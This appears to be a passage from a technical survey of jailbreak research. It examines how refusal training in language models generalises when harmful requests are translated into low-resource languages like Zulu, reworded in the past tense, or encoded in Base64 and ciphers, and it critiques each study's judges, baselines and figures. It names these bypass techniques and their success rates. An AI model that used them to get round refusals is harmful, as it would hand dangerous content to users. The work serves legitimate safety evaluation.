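Translating a request changes its words but should preserve its meaning. It also directly tests mismatched generalisation, because models have some command of many languages that hardly appear in their refusal training.

Researchers call a language low-resource when little text in it is available for training, but they draw the line in different places. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, count Bengali as mid-resource and Arabic as high-resource. The MultiJail benchmark (Deng et al., 2023) counts Bengali as low-resource and Arabic as mid-resource. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) points out that resource status has several dimensions. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, note that the major languages of South Asia have huge numbers of speakers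 but little digital text. The "low-resource" averages in two studies may therefore cover quite different languages.

### The round trip

To test whether a model refuses harmful requests in a language such as Zulu, a researcher translates the requests from English, sends them to the model and translates the replies back into English. A judge then compares each reply with the original request. An error at any of these steps can look like a change in the model's behaviour.

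Translation can make a harmless request look violent. If a question uses "kill" for something that isn't alive, the translator might pick a verb that applies only to living things, and the model would refuse a question it would otherwise have answered. With harmful requests, the opposite error matters more, because a translation that loses the harmful part can produce a false violation, just as a softened paraphrase can. A second translator can catch many such errors by translating the text back into English before anyone sends it to a model.

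A model that is weak in a language may misread the request, repeat itself or write ungrammatical text. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that researchers can mistake these failures for a safety result. It instead gives the model prewritten answers and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. This avoids bad grammar, but it can't show whether the model would have written anything usable.

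Software that translates a model's reply into English can make a useless answer look usable by turning broken text into fluent English. It can also garble a usable answer.

A judge who reads the language can label responses without translating them back into English, but model judges are less reliable outside English. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 model judges with human labels. For 13 of them, agreement was lower on responses to Korean translations than on responses to the English originals. Claude Opus 4.5's kappa fell from 0.80 to 0.65. Korean has far more online text than Zulu, so judges probably do worse in Zulu. To address this problem, *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a test of English-to-Somali refusal gaps in open-weight models, had a native-speaking author check a sample of the judge's labels.

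### GPT-4 in twelve languages

Yong and colleagues ran an early version of this test, and later studies often start from it. They translated the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into 12 languages with Google Translate and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at temperature zero. They then translated the replies back and labelled each one by hand. A reply counted as compliance if it engaged with the request and stayed on topic, as a refusal if GPT-4 identified the request as harmful and declined, and otherwise as unclear.

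The table gives results, in per cent, for English and seven of the languages. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, leaves out the unclear replies.

| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear | Complied, among clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 | 75.6 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 | 48.8 |
| Hmong | 28.8 | 4.6 | 66.5 | 86.2 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 | 46.6 |
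| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 | 14.1 |
| Hindi | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 2.7 | 96.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

GPT-4 refused 515 of the 520 requests in English and answered the other five, so the compliance rate in each language is very close to the violation rate. For Zulu, the violation rate is between 52.6% and 53.6%, depending on how many of those five requests GPT-4 also answered in Zulu.

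The unclear replies were neither refusals nor harmful compliance. In some, GPT-4 repeated phrases or wrote nonsense. In others, it explained a sensitive word without helping, misread the request (for example, by taking "script" to mean a play), or just identified the language and translated the message into English. Yong and colleagues did not establish how many of these replies came from bad translations and how many from GPT-4's weak command of the language.

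Because some replies were unclear, the ranking of the languages depends on whether we count compliance or refusals. Hmong looks safer than Zulu if we count compliance, but GPT-4 refused only 24 of the 520 requests in Hmong, compared with 89 in Zulu. GPT-4 complied less often in Hmong mostly because its Hmong was poor.

The study's most quoted figure, 79%, is the share of requests for which GPT-4 complied in at least one of the four low-resource languages (a union, in the sense used earlier). No single language came near 79%. The same calculation gives 22% for four mid-resource languages (Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai and Hebrew) and 11% for four high-resource ones (Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi). The combined row lists the remaining 21% as "refused", although some of those requests got only unclear replies.

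If GPT-4's failures in the four low-resource languages had been independent, it would have failed on 84% of requests in at least one of them, so the failures overlapped only a little more than chance would predict. Zhou and colleagues found much more overlap between their five forms. One possible reason is that translation errors and misreadings spoil different requests in different languages, so a request that is garbled in Guarani may be clear in Scots Gaelic.

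The 79% counts on-topic replies, which need not contain anything usable, so it may overstate the rate of dangerous answers. Yong and colleagues report that many of the translated replies were coherent and harmful, but less detailed than the answers that a well-known English jailbreak produced. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so the results don't show how GPT-4 handles harmless ones in the same languages. Even so, the difference between 1% in English and 53% in Zulu is too big for these problems to explain. Yong and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing.

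### Checked translations and more languages

Two other collections from 2023 addressed the objection that nobody had checked the translations. One of them, MultiJail, uses human-checked translations in nine languages besides English. According to Lee and colleagues, the original MultiJail study also found that harmful requests were substantially more likely to draw unsafe answers in low-resource languages.

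The other collection, XSafety, has more kinds of prompt. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes how 2,800 prompts covering 14 safety issues were put into ten widely spoken languages. Professional translators corrected Google Translate's output, changing 15.5% of the text in the first round and 3.4% in the second. In a final inspection of a tenth of the data, more than 99% passed. Some of the changes adapted prompts to local culture rather than fixing errors, but the 15.5% figure still suggests that many raw machine translations need editing, even in languages as well supported as French and German. Yong and colleagues used raw machine translation for Zulu and Hmong, which are less well supported.

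All four models tested on XSafety gave more unsafe responses outside English. ChatGPT's rate was 1.0% in English and averaged 15.9% in the other nine languages, with a peak of 37.4% in Bengali. Google's PaLM 2 had rates of 10.3% and 18.7%. Many XSafety prompts are insults, statements or multiple-choice questions rather than requests for help, so unsafe responses include more than compliance with harmful requests.

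ChatGPT itself was the judge, and it read English back-translations. Three people checked 1,400 of its judgements and found 88.5% correct. But Wang and colleagues chose these people for their English, so the checkers could easily have missed errors that the back-translation introduced. The 11.5% error rate is also large compared with the 15-point gap, and could explain part of it if the errors were concentrated in languages other than English.

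### Models from 2025 and 2026

For the big commercial models, most of the average gap between low-resource and high-resource languages on these tests has disappeared. Lee and colleagues reran MultiJail on 13 models and collected 81,900 responses in ten languages. Models gave unsafe responses to 24.5% of prompts in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and to 22.2% in the high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese).

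The gap was half a point or less for GPT-5.2, o4-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and both Claude 4.5 models. Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 were 1.1 to 1.5 points safer in the low-resource languages. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.8 points less safe, which contradicts Lee and colleagues' statement that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was within one point. The largest gaps were in Mistral Large 3 (8.8 points), EXAONE 3.5 (9.4) and Llama 3.1 8B (17.4). The last two are small models from 2024, although the paper describes all 13 models as released in 2025 and 2026.

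The significance tests are hard to trust, so the sizes of the gaps are a better guide. Lee and colleagues report the overall gap of 2.3 points as not significant, but it would be highly significant in an ordinary chi-squared test on this many responses. They also mark Qwen 3's gap of 1.5 points as significant but leave Llama 3.1 8B's gap of 17.4 points unmarked.

A small gap also doesn't mean that refusals survive translation, because it is a net change. With unsafe rates above 20% in both groups, many refusals could become unsafe answers while a similar number of unsafe answers become refusals. The rerun included none of the four low-resource languages from Yong and colleagues' test, so it doesn't show whether the result for Zulu has changed.

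Lee and colleagues found mixed results for Korean. They had 1,235 harmful requests rewritten as short, plain questions and compared the English versions with Korean ones. Five closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, complied 4.5 points less often in Korean on average. Five open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4, complied 6.0 points more often. Translation seems to make the closed models more cautious, while the open ones still show a milder form of the 2023 problem. On SORRY-Bench, GPT-5.5 and two recent Claude models, all closed, also complied with fewer translated requests than original ones.

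Other recent work still finds that safeguards are weaker outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which people reviewed the model judge's labels and had the final say. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest at protecting intellectual property. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) finds that the models it tests refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with fewer resources, while still answering harmless ones.

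### How IndicSafe arrives at 12.8%

IndicSafe, from March 2026, reports a more alarming result. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri assembled 500 English prompts about South Asian subjects such as caste, religion and politics. Of these, 330 are in harmful categories, 125 are harmless controls and 45 are deliberately ambiguous. Native speakers translated the prompts into 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Nepali. Ten models answered the translations, and GPT-4o labelled the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous.

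Only 12.8% of prompts got the same label from the same model in all 12 translations. This is compatible with most translations of a prompt getting the same label. If each translation independently got the prompt's usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would match for about 12% of prompts (0.84^12). A second consistency score, which the paper defines less precisely, ranges from 58.0% for Mistral 7B to 84.8% for Grok-3.

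The labelling also creates some disagreement. GPT-4o's instructions placed an appropriate refusal under "safe" even though "refusal" was a separate label, so GPT-4o could label two identical refusals differently. The instructions also counted factually wrong answers as unsafe, so a model with poor Odia could score badly without producing anything dangerous. Responses stopped at 200 tokens, and one of the paper's examples, in Kannada, was ambiguous partly because it was incomplete. In a check of 3,000 responses, GPT-4o's agreement with human labels ranged from a kappa of 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi.

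The translations are better than most but contain errors. Reviewers checked 720 of the 6,000 and replaced 28. If the unchecked translations have faults at the same rate, spread randomly, about a third of the 500 prompts have at least one faulty version among the 12. These faults matter a great deal because a single bad version can distort the measure.

All 60,000 responses are to the 12 translations, so the study compares translations with one another. It does not give the share of English refusals that no longer hold when the prompt is translated, which is what the refusal relation is about.

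The differences between models are too large to be explained by labeling errors. Grok-3 gave unsafe responses to 1.0% of prompts and Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.6%, while Qwen 1.5 7B did so for 49.5%. Over-refusal also depended on language. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless controls in Punjabi and 30.4% in Bengali, and Llama 4 refused 23.2% in Telugu. These models break the mirror relation in some languages, and in a test with only harmful prompts the extra refusals would have counted as a success.

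### The languages that developers test

The safety results that developers publish in their system cards cover only the languages they chose to test. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between languages, and refused 0.06% of harmless ones.

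That list leaves out Zulu, Hmong, Guarani and Scots Gaelic, as well as all three low-resource languages in MultiJail. It includes only one of IndicSafe's 12 languages, Hindi.

Mythos Preview may well refuse harmful requests in Zulu, but results in these seven languages are poor evidence of it. GPT-4 would also have looked fairly consistent on such a list in 2023. Yong and colleagues tested four of the seven languages and found that GPT-4 complied with 1.0% of harmful requests in English, 2.7% in Mandarin, 3.7% in Arabic and 6.5% in Hindi. In Zulu, which is not among the seven, it complied with 53%.

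Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as multilingual, with output quality that varies by language, and reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra claims that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Overall results like these can hide poor safety in one language. If 1% of the test prompts were in Zulu and a model went from refusing all of them to refusing half, its overall refusal rate would fall by only half a percentage point.

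Outside researchers have measured refusals by language in OpenAI and Google models, both in the rerun of MultiJail and in *HealMed* (2026), which used harmless medical questions in nine languages. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o declined 2.0% of the questions in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English. GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash declined none. On medical questions, these newer models don't seem to stay safe in African languages by refusing everything. The test included no harmful requests, so it doesn't show how Google's models treat them in Zulu.

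### Same words, different harm

An accurate translation can still change how harmful a request is. For example, a prompt about a particular American agency concerns a domestic matter for an American reader but a foreign one for a Korean reader. Some prompts become irrelevant when translated. Wang and colleagues built most of XSafety from a Chinese collection and removed prompts tied to China, such as one about migrants to Beijing and Shanghai. They also told the translators to adjust a sentence if it no longer represented the harm in the new culture.

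Pattnayak and Chowdhuri gave their translators similar freedom. The translators had to preserve each prompt's intent and tone without softening it, but could replace references that made no sense locally. These replacements make the prompts more realistic but weaken the comparison between languages. If the Tamil and Punjabi versions of a prompt refer to different things, a difference between the responses could come from the reference or from the language.

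Lee and colleagues separated the effect of language from the effect of cultural references. They took 670 requests that mention specific places or institutions and prepared four versions of each, two in English and two in Korean, with one version in each language using American references and the other using Korean ones. Native Korean speakers translated the requests, chose comparable Korean institutions, and translated the results back into English as a check. The prompts used jailbreak tactics such as role play. Judges scored each response from 0 to 100 based on which pieces of harmful information it contained, giving more weight to the more dangerous pieces.

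All 14 models scored lower, meaning safer, when an English prompt had Korean references instead of American ones. Across all versions, changing the references lowered the score by about 4 points on average. Changing the language had a larger effect, about 10 points on a separate set of 565 prompts with no local references.

Both effects need careful interpretation. Red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) had refined many of these prompts against American models, so the tactics may work less well after any change. When Lee and colleagues removed the tactics, the average effect of language fell from 10 points to 0.9. Some of the extra safety in Korean was also general caution, because the models refused more of the matching harmless prompts too, in some cases at about double the English rate. The direction isn't settled either, since Lee and colleagues cite another Korean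 benchmark, CAGE, in which culturally adapted prompts succeeded more often than direct translations.

To test the refusal relation, a translation has to keep the original request's references. A request about a Korean institution is not the same as one about its American counterpart, even if the two are equally dangerous, so refusing one and answering the other would not violate the relation. But people in Seoul mostly ask about Korea, and a test made of translated American requests won't show how a model treats those questions.

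## Past and future tense

Changing a request's tense alters it much less than translating it does. "How do I close a frozen program?" and "How did people close frozen programs?" share most of their words, and any chat model can read both. If a model refuses a harmful request in one tense and answers it in the other, the reason can't be weak language skills or a translation error. But changing the tense may also slightly change what is being requested, which makes the results harder to interpret.

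*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that leading models of the time often answered harmful requests when they were rephrased as questions about the past. Most later work on tense starts from this paper.

### Twenty rewordings per request

The researchers took 100 harmful requests in ten categories from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded each request 20 times as a question in the past tense, and the researchers sent the results to eight models. They set the temperature to 1 for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and the tested models, so the wordings and the responses varied. They counted the attack as successful on a request if at least one of the 20 responses was harmful.

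Three judges labelled the responses. GPT-4 rated them from 1 to 10, with 10 for a response that fully carried out the harmful task. Llama 3 70B labelled them safe or unsafe, with instructions to use "unsafe" only for responses with specific harmful details. The third judge was a rule that checked for stock refusal phrases.

The table gives harmful compliance rates as percentages. GPT-4 judged the responses in the "direct" and future-tense columns. R2D2 is a research model trained to withstand one kind of automated jailbreak.

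| Model | Direct | Past (GPT-4) | Past (rule) | Past (Llama 3) | Future (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 32 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 61 | 25 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 73 | 47 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 74 | 68 | 51 | 59 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6 | 82 | 70 | 41 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 80 | 66 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 73 | 65 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 79 | 56 | 94 |

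The researchers gave Llama 3 8B a standing instruction that stressed safety. They ran the other models with their default instructions or none.

For comparison, the researchers tested strings of characters that an optimisation program had tuned to overcome refusals in Vicuna, an older open model. As scored by the Llama 3 judge, these strings worked on 47% of the requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same share as the past tense. On GPT-4o they worked on 1%, against 65% for the past tense. GPT-4o therefore resisted the known attack better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but was more vulnerable to the unfamiliar past-tense one.

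### What the baseline leaves open

The past-tense figures come from 20 attempts per request. The paper describes the baseline only as "direct requests" and does not give the number of attempts. If each direct request was sent only once, the comparison mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of repeated attempts.

Repeated attempts alone can't explain the result for GPT-4o. If it complied with direct requests 1% of the time on average, 20 tries at each would succeed at least once for at most 18% of them. The any-of-k formula gives this maximum when every request is equally likely to succeed. The 1% rate is a rough estimate based on one success in 100, but even a true rate of 5%, about the highest that result allows, would raise the maximum to only 64%, well below 88%.

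The baseline is less informative for the models that never complied with a direct request. A true success rate of 3% could produce no successes in 100 requests, yet 20 tries at each request could then break as many as 46% of them. That is not far below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 53% and well above Llama 3 8B's 27%.

A fairer comparison uses only the first attempt, which excludes the effect of repetition. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the harmful requests when they were made directly and 57% after a single past-tense rewording. The other 19 attempts added 31 percentage points.

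Some of GPT-4o's refusals were more robust than others, since it refused 12 requests in all 20 attempts. For most models, the success rate began to level off after about ten attempts. The researchers still reached a 100% success rate on GPT-4o when they used 100 attempts on a different set of 50 requests from AdvBench.

### Judges and kinds of harm

These results depend heavily on the choice of judge. The harmful compliance rate for GPT-4o is 88% with GPT-4 as the judge, 73% with the refusal-phrase rule and 65% with Llama 3 70B. The averages over the eight models are 72%, 67% and 45%, respectively.

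Llama 3 8B was the most robust model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second most robust under all three judges, but the rest of the ranking depends on the judge. R2D2 is worst under GPT-4 but only third worst under Llama 3. The rule is clearly faulty, since it scored GPT-4o mini at 34% on direct requests, where the other two judges scored it at 1%. Some of those responses were presumably refusals in wording that the rule didn't detect.

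Taking the best of 20 attempts also makes a false alarm from the judge more likely. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 is 33%. The low baseline figures don't rule this out, because plain refusals are easier to label than historical answers about dangerous subjects.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) finds the same dependence with other attacks. Eight attacks on three models succeeded 68.3%, 20.0% or 26.8% of the time on average, depending on how the researchers judged success. One attack had a success rate of 52.7% under one judging procedure and 6.7% under another.

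The results also differed by subject. For most of the eight models, past-tense questions worked almost every time on requests about hacking, fraud, economic harm and government decisions, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that these last requests contain more conspicuous words, which may be enough to trigger a refusal in any tense. Each category has only about ten requests, so a single request can move a score by ten points and only the broad pattern is reliable.

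They also noticed that the method worked poorly for very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event, and best where the answer was general knowledge. This fits another explanation, which is that a question about the past can draw out how something was done but is poorly suited to requesting a poem.

### Future tense and the change from order to question

Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the experiment with questions about the future, again with 20 attempts. As labeled by GPT-4, harmful compliance was lower than with the past tense in all eight models. It fell from 88% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

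The paper offers two hypotheses for the difference between tenses. The harmful requests in refusal training data may be about the future or hypothetical events more often than about the past, or the models may treat a plan as more dangerous than a past event. The experiment can't distinguish between these hypotheses because either would produce the same figures.

The future-tense test also partly fixes the baseline problem. Claude received 20 reworded questions per request in both tenses but complied far more often in the past tense, so neither repetition nor rewording in general explains its 53%. The test gives no such support for R2D2. With GPT-4 as judge, its past and future results are within four points of each other, and the other two judges rate the future tense as more effective. Readers can't check how the future-tense versions were produced, because the appendix prints the past-tense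 instruction again where the future-tense one should be.

In both experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed the tense of the requests and also turned most of them from orders into questions. *Mood Matters* separates the two changes by comparing each order with questions in the present, past and future tense. It uses the same 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and the 100 matched harmless ones. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, responded to each prompt once, and the table shows how many harmful and harmless requests it refused. The last column is the harm gap in percentage points, calculated from the other two.

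| Form of the prompt | Harmful, refused | Harmless, refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Question, present tense | 89 | 16 | 73 |
| Question, past tense | 83 | 17 | 66 |
| Question, future tense | 88 | 16 | 72 |

Turning an order into a present-tense question made this model more lenient with both harmful and harmless requests, so the harm gap barely moved. Putting the question in the past tense made the model refuse six fewer harmful requests than the present-tense question did, but no fewer harmless ones. The future tense made almost no difference. The pattern suggests that the question form and the past tense have different effects, but six requests out of 100 is a small difference that could partly be chance, and this is one small model.

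A second experiment in *Mood Matters* had similar results, with larger numbers. The researchers trained two chat models from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, one with no refusal examples and the other with a small number, all responding to orders. They then tried each form of a request ten times, including orders, which avoids the uncertainty over the 2024 baseline. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests that got harmful compliance at least once.

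| Form of the prompt | No refusal examples | Refusal examples for orders only |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 38 | 0 |
| Question, present tense | 69 | 38 |
| Question, past tense | 86 | 58 |
| Question, future tense | 76 | 40 |

Requests phrased as orders never worked on the second model, even with ten tries. Present-tense questions got past 38% of the refusals, and past-tense questions got past 58%. The question form therefore accounted for roughly two thirds of the total effect, and the tense for one third.

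The gap in harmful compliance between past-tense and present-tense questions was 17 points in the first model, which was trained without refusal examples, and 20 points in the model trained with them. This complicates the usual explanation, given by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, that refusal training lacks past-tense examples. The refusal examples lowered harmful compliance by 31 points for present-tense questions and 28 for past-tense ones, so their effect carried over to the past tense only slightly weakened. Something else, perhaps a difference in the information requested, accounts for much of the remaining gap. Each model was trained only once, so the exact sizes of these differences may not replicate.

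In all 16 open models that the researchers tested, hypothetical phrasing raised compliance more than the past tense did. Compliance was 15 to 71 points higher with hypothetical phrasing than with requests phrased as orders.

### Training a model on past-tense refusals

Andriushchenko and Flammarion next tested whether more training would fix the problem. They split the 100 requests into equal training and test sets. They made 394 past-tense questions from the training requests, paired each with a one-sentence refusal, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these pairs together with ordinary conversations.

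The number of refusal examples stayed at 394, while the number of ordinary conversations ranged from about 900 in the mixture with 30% refusals to about 19,300 in the mixture with 2%. The over-refusal column gives the share of JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests that each model refused. GPT-4 judged the past-tense responses.

| Refusals in the training mixture | Harmful compliance, past tense (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
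|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

After training on a few hundred past-tense examples, the model learned to refuse past-tense questions about requests it had never seen. This supports the view that the original failure came at least partly from a gap in the training data.

The 5% mixture eliminated harmful compliance, but the model then refused 22% of the harmless requests, up from 3%. With the 30% mixture, it refused most of them. The 2% mixture is the best compromise of the four, and it also beats Llama 3 8B, which had 27% harmful compliance and 19% over-refusal. The researchers expect that more data would improve the trade-off.

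The test set has only 50 requests, so the rise from 0% to 2% between the second and third mixtures is a single request. A bigger problem is that the paper doesn't report how often the fine-tuned models refuse harmless questions in the past tense. They were trained on hundreds of past-tense questions followed by refusals, so they may have learned to refuse questions about history in general.

### Reasoning models and later systems

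OpenAI's o1 models, released while this work was under way, write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI had trained that reasoning on its usage policies and reported large gains against jailbreaks. Putting harmful requests in the past tense still raised compliance from 3% to 84% for o1-mini and from 2% to 78% for o1-preview, by GPT-4's labels. By the Llama 3 judge's labels, it rose to 50% for both. With future-tense questions, compliance reached 45% and 56% by GPT-4's labels.

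Andriushchenko and Flammarion add that many of these answers were less useful to an attacker than the percentages imply. A model might give general advice on writing an article when the original request was for the article itself, or describe a process without giving a full recipe. Both language-model judges counted such answers as successes. The summaries of the models' reasoning often described a question as potentially harmful but acceptable because it was about history.

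The baseline is also unusual because a filter in front of the o1 models blocked 78% of the direct requests and 27% of the past-tense ones before the models could respond. The filter may therefore account for much of the difference between the two conditions, but the researchers couldn't inspect how it worked. A user sees the same result whether the filter or the model blocks a request, but the figures are weak evidence of how well the models themselves had learned to refuse.

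*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that the weakness persisted in the leading models of late 2025. GPT-5.1 responded safely to 45.8% of present-tense prompts and 15.8% of past-tense ones. Claude Opus 4.5 responded safely to 44.2% and 18.3%, respectively, and Gemini 3 Pro responded safely to 12.5% of the past-tense prompts. On average, the three models responded unsafely to 84.4% of past-tense prompts.

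The present-tense scores are surprisingly low. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests in 2024, and Moshood and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused more than 95% of their plain harmful prompts. A test in which more than half of the present-tense prompts get unsafe responses must use a different kind of prompt or a different standard of safety, so its percentages aren't comparable with those from JailbreakBench. The differences between tenses are more informative, and GPT-5.1's 30-point drop is evidence that tense matters, because the prompts and the judging should affect each tense in much the same way.

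The future tense had the opposite effect from the one in the 2024 study. Claude's safe responses rose to 66.7%, and across the three models the future tense reduced unsafe responses by 29% relative to the present. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found more compliance with future-tense questions than with direct requests, but they gave the questions 20 attempts and may have given the direct requests only one. In *Mood Matters*, future and present questions had almost the same results in the two models with some refusal training. The evidence that the past tense weakens refusals is therefore fairly consistent, but the evidence on the future tense is mixed.

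Moshood and colleagues' tests don't show whether GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 share the problem, because none of their seven kinds of alteration changes the tense.

### Whether the question still asks for the same thing

Whether a past-tense question preserves the intent of the original request depends on what the request was for.

"Explain how to fix a leaking tap" and "How did people fix leaking taps?" both ask for a method. Taps haven't changed much, so a good answer to the second would let the reader fix one today. "Write a speech for my sister's wedding" and "How did people write wedding speeches?" differ much more, because the first asks for a speech and the second asks how people wrote them. After reading an answer to the second, the reader would still have to write the speech.

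Harmful requests divide in the same way. If the original request asks for a procedure, a detailed account of how people carried it out gives nearly the same information, so a model that refuses the original should also refuse the past-tense version. If the original request asks for a finished product, such as a threatening letter or a working program, a historical answer may contain no part of it, and a model that refuses to make the product but describes the history is being consistent.

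*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* suggests that models respond to this distinction. Of the refused benchmark requests that its raters agreed on, 91.7% asked for something a person could use, and refusals disappeared when the researchers changed what the requests asked the model to deliver. Some refusals could disappear after a tense change for the same reason, which would not be a fault in the model. However, refusals increased in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* when researchers turned orders into questions about whether an act was acceptable.

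The judges in the 2024 study compared each response with the original request, not the reworded question, so a harmless piece of history should have counted as safe. Llama 3 70B, one of the judges, also had instructions to look for specific details, and it still found harmful compliance on 65% of the requests for GPT-4o. This is good evidence that many of the answers contained what the original request had asked for.

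It is weaker evidence about how many refusals fail when the tense changes. The o1 results show that both language-model judges accepted answers that gave general advice instead of the requested product. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report no human labels for the responses and no check that each reworded question kept its intent. In Moshood and colleagues' study, which had both checks, only 19 of 312 apparent violations passed them. That study used different alterations and newer models, so the same proportion can't be assumed for tense changes, but it shows how inaccurate automatic labels can be.

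It also matters whether an answer contains usable content, because people have legitimate reasons to ask about history. A student may want to know how a famous bank fraud worked, and a good answer explains it without giving instructions for repeating it. A test that rewarded only refusals would score a model higher for refusing to discuss the fraud.

A sound test of tense would therefore use requests for information and exclude requests for finished products. It would compare present-tense and past-tense questions, with the same number of attempts at each, and a judge would check every answer for the details that made the original request dangerous. The test would also include harmless historical questions in both tenses, to show whether a model that passes has learned to recognise the harm or just to refuse questions in the past tense.

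## Base64, ciphers and lookalike characters

Encoding can replace every character in a request without changing what it asks for. Testers therefore don't have to judge whether the original and encoded prompts mean the same thing. That judgment is the main difficulty in testing paraphrases, translations and changes of tense. A change of tense, for example, keeps most of a request's words but can alter what it asks for.

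Encoding brings a different difficulty, which is that a model can look safe only because it can't read the text.

### What an encoding preserves

Computers usually store each letter of English text as a byte, which is eight binary digits. Base64 joins these bytes, splits the result into groups of six digits, and writes each group as one of 64 characters (A to Z, a to z, 0 to 9, + and /). The table shows the steps for the word "cat".

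| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Bytes for c, a and t | 01100011 01100001 01110100 |
| The same digits in sixes | 011000 110110 000101 110100 |
| Each group as a number | 24, 54, 5, 52 |
| Base64 | Y2F0 |

The regrouping loses no digits and uses no key, so anyone can reverse the steps and recover "cat". Programmers use Base64 to send files through systems that accept only text. It still hides words from a program that searches for them. The phrase "a cat" becomes YSBjYXQ=, which doesn't contain Y2F0, because the two extra characters change how the digits of "cat" are split into groups of six.

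Simple ciphers replace letters by a rule. The Caesar cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, ROT13 moves it 13 places, and Atbash swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. Lookalike characters, also called homoglyphs, are letters from different alphabets that look the same on most screens, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". They have different codes, so swapping one for the other changes the model's input, though a person may not notice.

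A reader must be able to decode these encodings to understand the intent of a request. An encoded harmful request could fail to get a harmful answer for three reasons.

| What happened | Can the model decode the text? | Harmless requests in the same encoding |
|---|---|---|
| It understood the request and refused it | Yes | It answers them |
| It couldn't read the request | No | It fails to answer them |
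| It refuses anything in that format | Either | It refuses them |

A count of refusals can look the same in all three cases, so a researcher also has to test whether the model can decode the text and how it responds to harmless requests in the same encoding. If the model understands a harmful request and refuses it, its refusal training has carried over to the new format, but a failure to read the format gives no evidence about its refusals.

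### Base64 in early 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested Base64 in April and May 2023 for *Jailbroken*. They adapted 32 harmful requests from safety tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, sent them to three models at temperature zero and labelled the replies by hand. A reply was "unclear" if the model neither refused nor gave harmful content on the subject, often because it didn't understand the prompt. Each cell gives the percentages of harmful, refused and unclear replies, in that order.

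| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 3 / 94 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 3 / 97 / 0 |
| Base64 with no other text | 16 / 81 / 3 | 3 / 94 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Base64 with an instruction to respond | 9 / 88 / 3 | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 53 / 47 |
| The same, with the reply also in Base64 | 34 / 66 / 0 | 38 / 56 / 6 | 3 / 6 / 91 |

The best-known figures, 34% for GPT-4 and 38% for Claude, come from the last row, where the prompt encodes the request and also asks for an encoded reply. The row with no text besides the encoded request comes closest to testing encoding alone. In that row, GPT-4 complied with five of the 32 requests, up from one in plain English, and Claude complied with one, up from none. These differences are small, so they are weak evidence that encoding the request alone breaks refusals.

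The researchers suggest that the opening words of a reply help determine whether the model refuses, which would explain why encoding the reply mattered so much.

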